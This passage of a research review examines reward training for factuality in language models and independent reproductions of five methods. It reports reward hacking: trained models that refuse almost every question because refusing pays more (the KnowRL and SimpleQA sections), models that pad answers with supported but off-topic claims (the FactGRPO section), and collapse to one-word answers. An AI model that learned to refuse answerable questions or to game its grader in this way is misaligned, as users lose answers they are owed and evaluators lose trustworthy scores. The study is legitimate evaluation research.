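The most useful human evaluation has people rate a model's answers before and after reward training. Two of the older projects, GopherCite and FactTune, did this. Their raters saw improvements, but GopherCite's samples were small (115 and 121 questions), and FactTune's gain on medical questions was smaller in the human ratings than in the automatic score.

The human checks in the newer work are narrower. The 30 answers that Huang and colleagues read show what still goes wrong, but not how much training helped.

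Zhang and colleagues checked the judge instead of the agent, using answers from before RL. The judge was 95.1% accurate on 164 statements, so it got about eight wrong, but the accuracy figure doesn't show whether it was too lenient or too strict on those.

A second sample of that size, taken from the agent after RL, would have revealed a large rise in f during training. If 40% of the 164 statements lacked support, as in the example at the start of this section, a judge with f = 0.15 would pass about 10 of the unsupported ones, and a judge with f = 0.50 would pass about 33.

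Chen and colleagues did not have people check their model's answers because each check would cost about $4. At that rate, checking all 183 test biographies before and after training would cost about $1,500, which is not much for a project that ran its verifier on 32 high-end GPUs and its training on 40 more. *FactAlign* gives the same price as its reason for using an automatic evaluator and reports no human ratings.

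The table shows how the main results fared. "Same" means that the test kept the judge or the evidence used in training.

| Result | Another judge | Other evidence | Unfamiliar task | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, citation support | Partly: PPO trained with a smaller entailment model, rejection sampling with the test model | Same web crawl as ELI5 | Passed: 14.8 points on ExpertQA | Read 30 answers after training |
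| *FactAlign*, F1@100 | Same | Same | Passed with a smaller gain: 4.0 points from factual data on new topics, 7.0 on familiar ones | None |
| Chen and colleagues, precision | Passed: 12.2 points from RL, with related models and the same procedure | Same | Passed: 4 to 28 points from RL across six sets | None |
| Shao and colleagues, citation precision | Passed: 23 points from RL, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same: the agent's own snippets | Unclear: no supervised baseline on GeneticDiseasesQA | Experts supplied reference facts, GPT-4.1 scored |
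| Shao and colleagues, short answers | Passed: GPT-4.1 | Passed: reference answers | Passed: 4.4 points from RL | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, citation support | Same | Same | Not measured: the report scores leave out citations | Checked the judge on 10 answers from before RL |

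## Do the gains survive independent reproduction?

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods from their published descriptions, and none reproduced its results in full. When they trained all five on the same base model and scored them the same way, no method beat that base model by a substantial margin. The five reruns fell short for different reasons, and some lacked parts of the original method or had a fraction of its training. One published gain reappeared, but in a model that declined to answer 93% of the questions.

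Of the five methods, FLAME and FactAlign use preference training, while KnowRL, FAITH, and FactGRPO (Amatya and colleagues' name for the method of Chen and colleagues) use RL. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five teams about gaps between the papers and the released code, and only the FAITH team had replied by the time of publication.

### FLAME and FactAlign

Lin and colleagues released neither FLAME's code nor its reward models, so Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the training data from public sources and used open models for the rewards. They also judged helpfulness with a newer version of GPT-4 Turbo, because OpenAI had retired the one used in the original. They retrained all four variants of Llama-2 70B. The first three columns give FActScore.

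| Llama-2 70B, retrained | Biographies | FAVA | Fact-seeking prompts | Win rate against standard SFT + DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 53.9 | 54.7 | 44.3 | 26.1% |
| Standard SFT + DPO | 51.6 | 51.5 | 43.7 | 50.0% |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 54.6 | 54.2 | 45.5 | 19.3% |
| FLAME | 54.2 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 37.7% |

Amatya and colleagues count the factuality claim as reproduced because FLAME's biographies scored above the published 47.9. But all four models scored higher than their published counterparts, so the gaps between models are more informative. FLAME beat standard training by 2.6 points on biographies, about half the published 5.6, and had no advantage on FAVA. Standard supervised training, which did not target factuality, came within 0.3 points of FLAME on biographies.

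The helpfulness claim did not reproduce. FLAME won 37.7% of comparisons against the standard model, whereas Lin and colleagues had reported 51.2%. The substituted reward models or the newer judge may account for some of that difference, but one training run isn't enough to separate their effects.

Amatya and colleagues ran 190 prompts through the released FactAlign model and the Llama 3 8B model it was trained from. FactAlign's F1@100 was 2.68 points higher (95% interval 1.28 to 4.15), compared with a published gain of 7.3. Precision rose from 67.5% to 73.0%, close to the published improvement, but the number of supported claims rose only from 30.5 to 32.4. The gain in accuracy was therefore reproduced more closely than the gain in detail. With Wikipedia as the evidence instead of web search, the gain in F1@100 was 3.13 points.

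Differences this small can easily arise by chance. When the team scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts, the scores differed by 1.5 points. The team therefore scored both models in one session and compared them prompt by prompt.

Retraining FactAlign without general preference data lowered F1@100 by 2.64 points, compared with a published gain of 24.8 for the complete method. The team ran three rounds on Gemma 2B, as in the original, but the original mixed in the general data. The closest published comparison is the ablation that also left out this data, which lost 0.4 points after one round. The rerun therefore confirms that the general data is essential, but it does not test whether the complete recipe works as reported.

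### FactGRPO with a tenth of the training

Amatya and colleagues reran FactGRPO on two GPUs for 400 steps, about 11% of the original training. They trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and kept the model's own weights fixed. Chen and colleagues had trained the whole model on 40 high-end GPUs.

In the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on Alpaca-Fact, the fact-seeking prompts from AlpacaEval. The published gains were much larger, at 21.2 and 19.5 points. Supported claims per answer fell by one or two, whereas the original paper reported increases. The average training reward rose by only 0.014, while individual batches varied by as much as 0.9, so the model had hardly begun to optimize its reward. Amatya and colleagues had predicted a small gain, and they say the run shows what a tenth of the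 budget achieves rather than how well the method works.

The short RL run can't explain the whole shortfall. In the original experiment, the supervised stage raised precision by about 10 points on both biographies and Alpaca-Fact before any RL. Amatya and colleagues trained their supervised stage on the same 3,000 released examples, but it changed precision by only 0.2 points on each set in their common benchmark. The adapter could account for the difference. The evaluation could too, since the same untrained Llama scored 25.9% on biographies in the original and about 35% in the reproduction.

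### KnowRL's reward for refusing

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trains reasoning models on short factual questions with known answers. A supervised "cold start" stage uses about 1,800 worked answers from DeepSeek-R1, and GRPO then runs for 150 steps. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1, and a wrong answer loses 1 but can recover up to 1 point if Wikipedia supports the facts in the model's reasoning. A separate term adds or subtracts 1 point for format.

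Suppose the model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Leaving out the format and fact terms, an attempt earns on average

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

A refusal scores 1, and an answer with probability p of being right scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing is better whenever p is below 2/3. The fact term lowers this threshold a little. If wrong answers recover f points on average, the threshold becomes (2 − f)/(3 − f), which is 0.6 for f = 0.5 and never drops below one half. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the models that Ren and colleagues trained start out answering only a few percent correctly, so refusing is almost always the best policy there.

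Whether the model learns that policy depends on the training settings. The released code has a learning rate ten times higher than the paper's, and Amatya and colleagues tried both. The table shows the percentage of training answers that were refusals.

| KnowRL run | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Final fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper's settings, with cold start | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Paper's settings, no cold start | 7.2 | 33.7 | 96.8 |
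| The same, with a bug in the fact term repaired | 7.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Released settings, no cold start | 65.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Released settings, with cold start | 0.9 | 85.2 | 98.4 |

Four of the five runs ended in near-total refusal. A bug had dropped the opening tag of the model's reasoning before fact-checking, which cut extracted facts from 11.8 to 5.3 per answer. Fixing the bug didn't help.

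Only the cold start combined with the low learning rate prevented the collapse, probably because the cold start had already cut the model's refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a sample of 300 questions. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model samples, and this model rarely refused. Its average reward, excluding format, settled at −0.64. Refusing every question would have earned 1 and is the policy the reward favors most.

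The model that Ren and colleagues released behaves more like the collapsed runs. On 500 SimpleQA questions, Amatya and colleagues found that accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, close to the published rise from 1.92% to 4.56%. But refusals also rose, from 10.2% to 93.0%. The starting model attempted 449 questions and got 9 right, while the trained model attempted 35 and got 2 right.

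The results Ren and colleagues report with refusals counted are less extreme but point the same way. Averaged over five answers per question, refusals on SimpleQA rose from 34.3% to 48.9% for one model and from 35.7% to 56.6% for another, Skywork-OR1-7B. Wrong answers fell by 14 and 19 points, which users might welcome. Ren and colleagues interpret the added refusals as the model learning where its knowledge ends, which should raise accuracy on the questions it still answers. Accuracy on those questions rose slightly for the first model, from 4.9% to 5.5%, but went from 7.5% to 7.3% for Skywork, about what you would expect if the model declined questions at random.

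Punishing refusals isn't a good alternative. When Ren and colleagues changed the refusal reward from +1 to −1, refusals rose at first, then dropped as the model learned to guess, and wrong answers reached 78.7%.

### How refusal spreads to questions the model can answer

A perfectly rational model would still answer every question where its chance of being correct is above the break-even probability. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why a model in training may not. They study rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, which make the break-even probability λ/(1 + λ). Subtracting 1 from each of KnowRL's three rewards gives this scheme with λ = 2, so the break-even probability is again 2/3.

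If the model attempts a question with probability a, the gradients from the reward and from the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point are both multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model attempts half the questions and about 0.01 when it attempts one in a hundred. If most attempts lose points, training lowers a, and because the same parameters govern many questions, a also falls on questions the model can answer. By then both gradients are too small to make the model start answering again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps.

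GRPO can make this worse when it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group of eight answers has one attempt and seven refusals, the attempt's advantage is √7 (about 2.6) if it is correct and −√7 if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty for a wrong answer. The model then learns to refuse when its probability of being correct is below one half, rather than below the threshold its designers chose.

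The proof covers simplified models, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary Transformer doesn't meet its assumptions. KnowRL's stable run also fits the theory poorly, since that model attempted nearly every question and lost points by doing so, yet didn't drift toward refusal in 150 steps.

Their remedy is to have the model answer every question and report its confidence, reward accurate confidence, and withhold low-confidence answers only after training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) keeps refusal in training but sets the reward for refusing question by question. The base reward is 1 minus the model's estimated chance of being right, after scaling by a "courage" factor. Without scaling, the base reward for refusing is 0.7 on a question the model gets right 30% of the time and 0.1 on one it gets right 90% of the time. If a training batch contains far more refusals than expected,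 the reward for refusing drops toward −1.

### FAITH's one-word answers

In *FAITH*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to teach a model what it knows by describing its knowledge in the prompt. For each question, they sample six answers and measure how many match the reference answer and how much the answers differ in meaning. A question counts as known and honestly answered if at least one answer matches and all six mean the same thing. The other combinations give three more states, such as not known but answered consistently. The model first learns to produce the reference answers, then trains with PPO. A separate model that reads Wikipedia passages then corrects its output.

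Amatya and colleagues rebuilt all of FAITH except the final correction step, which looks things up at answer time, because the training data for that step reached them too late. Their PPO run covered about a fifth of one pass through the data. It raised precision on questions classified as known by an average of 0.33 points across four datasets, compared with 1.20 for the published version without correction. The full system had gained about 10 points, so most of FAITH's published improvement seems to have come from the correction step rather than from the reward.

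The trained model never refused on three datasets and almost never on the fourth, although between 17% and 56% of the questions were classified as unknown. The reward formula in *FAITH* probably explains this. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, plus a bonus or penalty between −2 and +2 for the knowledge state. As written, the state is assigned to the question, so every response to that question gets the same adjustment, and the model can earn the extra point by guessing but not by refusing.

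FAITH's answers to long-form prompts became much shorter, with the average biography falling from 274 words to 3. Amatya and colleagues traced this mainly to the supervised stage, which trains on the short reference answers of quiz datasets. The average was already 3 words before PPO began. The reward also accepts any answer that contains the reference answer or is contained in it, which can give credit to incomplete answers but doesn't in itself favor short ones.

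Amatya and colleagues consider long answers a fair test because the paper presents FAITH as a general method for factuality. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving a short answer to a factual question. The three-word biographies are therefore better evidence of how well the method transfers to a new task than of whether it works on the original one.

### The common benchmark

The second experiment applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a rank-32 LoRA adapter. The tests were 1,000 SimpleQA questions, all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 495 biography prompts and 253 Alpaca-Fact prompts. GPT-4o graded the short answers, and VeriScore graded the long ones. All figures are percentages except the number of supported claims.

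| Model | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, declined | TruthfulQA, correct | Biographies, supported claims | Biographies, precision | Alpaca-Fact, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 61.8 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 62.1 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 81.3 | 43.5 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 59.8 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 82.2 | 40.3 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 58.2 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 62.4 |
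| FAITH | 4.9 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 10.1 |

None of the increases in this table is statistically significant. KnowRL's biographies became longer and significantly less precise. Most of KnowRL's reward stops working on open-ended prompts, because the model doesn't write the tags that the format term checks for, and the fact term searches Wikipedia for a page with the question as its title.

FLAME's accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but only because it declined to answer more questions. The total number it answered correctly fell slightly.

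FactGRPO and FAITH lost 18 and 25 points on TruthfulQA. Both losses were already there after the supervised stage, when FactGRPO scored 23.6% and FAITH 16.5%, so the rewards didn't cause them. The supervised stages had changed the format and length of the answers. For the methods with a separate supervised stage, reward training changed short-answer accuracy by less than 1 point and precision and F1@K by less than 3 points, and none of these changes was significant. Whether a method used RL or stored preference data also made no visible difference.

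Amatya and colleagues then scored every model's answers with every method's reward. The untrained model's answers scored higher than FLAME's own on FLAME's reward. FactGRPO's model scored highest on its own reward, but only because all the other models failed that reward's format check.

### Supported claims that don't answer the question

VeriScore gives credit for any claim the evidence supports, whether or not it helps the reader. *Core* (2024) pointed out that a biography of Joe Biden can reach perfect precision by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and proposed counting only informative claims.

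FactGRPO's reward has the same gap. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model from the first run said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil and named three famous ones. The answer earned 0.93 out of 1 for its facts. Asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67. Neither answer would have satisfied the relevance judge, but the judge's approval adds at most 0.1. An answer about the right person with 14 of 20 claims supported would earn 0.67 for its facts and 0.77 with the judge's approval, which is still less than the gardening answer earned.

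That first run had left out the judge term by mistake. The team repeated the training with it and found no measurable difference. The average reward in the rerun still rose with the number of off-topic supported claims in a biography.

To measure the problem, the team had a language model label each claim as relevant to the prompt or not, then rescored the answers without credit for supported claims that were off-topic.

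| Model | Biographies, precision | Biographies, F1@20 | Alpaca-Fact, precision | Alpaca-Fact, F1@19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.3 | 32.5 | 49.1 | 50.0 |
| FLAME | 29.4 | 32.4 | 50.0 | 49.2 |
| FactAlign | 28.4 | 32.6 | 48.4 | 47.8 |
| KnowRL | 23.7 | 29.1 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| FactGRPO | 30.1 | 34.2 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| FAITH | 37.2 | 3.6 | 9.7 | 1.2 |

The filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact for every model that answers at length. With web search as the evidence, only two gains over the untrained model were significant on the common benchmark, both after this filtering. One was FAITH's gain in precision on biographies, an artifact of answers that contain less than one claim on average. The other was FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain in F1@20 on biographies.

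The evidence that FactGRPO's training taught the model to pad is mixed. Amatya and colleagues stress that 36% of its biographies contain off-topic supported claims, but that is the low end of the range for models that answer at length (178 to 223 of 490 biographies, or 36% to 46%). The filter also lowered its precision on biographies by less than the untrained model's (4.1 points against 6.8). On Alpaca-Fact, however, FactGRPO lost 15.3 points, more than any other model, and went from the highest precision to a tie for the lowest among the models that write long answers. The reward clearly favors padding, but 400 steps with a nearly flat reward may have been too few for the model to learn to exploit this.

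### Changing the yardstick

Several measurement choices changed the scores more than any of the training methods did. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The untrained model's F1@K also depended on K. For the same biographies, it was 44.2 with K = 5, 37.1 with K = 20 and 33.1 with K = 29. FactGRPO's 1.7-point gain was significant with K = 20 but not with K = 23, which became the median when the rerun was added to the pool of models.

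The choice of evidence had the largest effect. When the team rechecked the biography claims against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models with long answers. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Some of those claims may be in the article but not in the 25-word passages that the search tool picked out.

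FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from slightly below the untrained model on precision to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. To a reader who trusts Wikipedia more than search snippets, FactGRPO would therefore look somewhat better than it does in the headline result.

The labels for short answers also depend on the judge. Regrading with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels, but FactGRPO and FAITH still came out far behind.

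Two authors also labeled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic verdicts. Both judged that 24 of these were not claims. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If these rates held for all the biography claims, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of about 57%. That figure is only illustrative, because the sample was balanced by verdict and the rates exclude claims the two disagreed about. A verifier this strict would penalize many supported claims during training.

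The relevance filter made similar errors. Annotators agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but 55% of its decisions to remove one, so the drops in precision after filtering are upper limits.

### Limits of the common benchmark

The common benchmark can rule out large, easily obtained gains on this Llama model, but it is much weaker evidence about the methods at full scale. Every run trained only a small adapter, and most had smaller budgets than in the original papers. Each method ran only once, so the variation across random seeds is unknown. A small but real difference could also fail to reach significance on a few hundred prompts.

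FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers. For the common benchmark, however, Amatya and colleagues reused the data from their 70B rerun, so the 8-billion-parameter Llama learned from answers written by Llama-2 70B. This may have reduced FLAME's advantage.

### Other reruns, and the missing one for citations

FactGRPO's reward has had more outside tests than the others because two rival teams ran versions of it as a baseline. Using their own software, Chen, Asai and colleagues got at least as large a gain on biographies as the original experiment. *Only Say What You Know* found almost no change in average precision across five models, and the rerun by Amatya and colleagues also gave a near-zero result. Still, the large gain shows that the effect isn't confined to the laboratory that first reported it.

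Amatya and colleagues did not test citation rewards, and there seems to be no published independent rerun of either the ALCE training of Huang and colleagues or DR Tulu. The closest is the Thai legal experiment, which repeated the ablation of citation rewards with another algorithm and found a different effect from citation rewards alone. DR Tulu would be easier to rerun than the ALCE training because Shao and colleagues have released the model, training data, rubrics and training software. Another team could retrain the agent without the guesswork about missing parts that Amatya and colleagues needed for FLAME.
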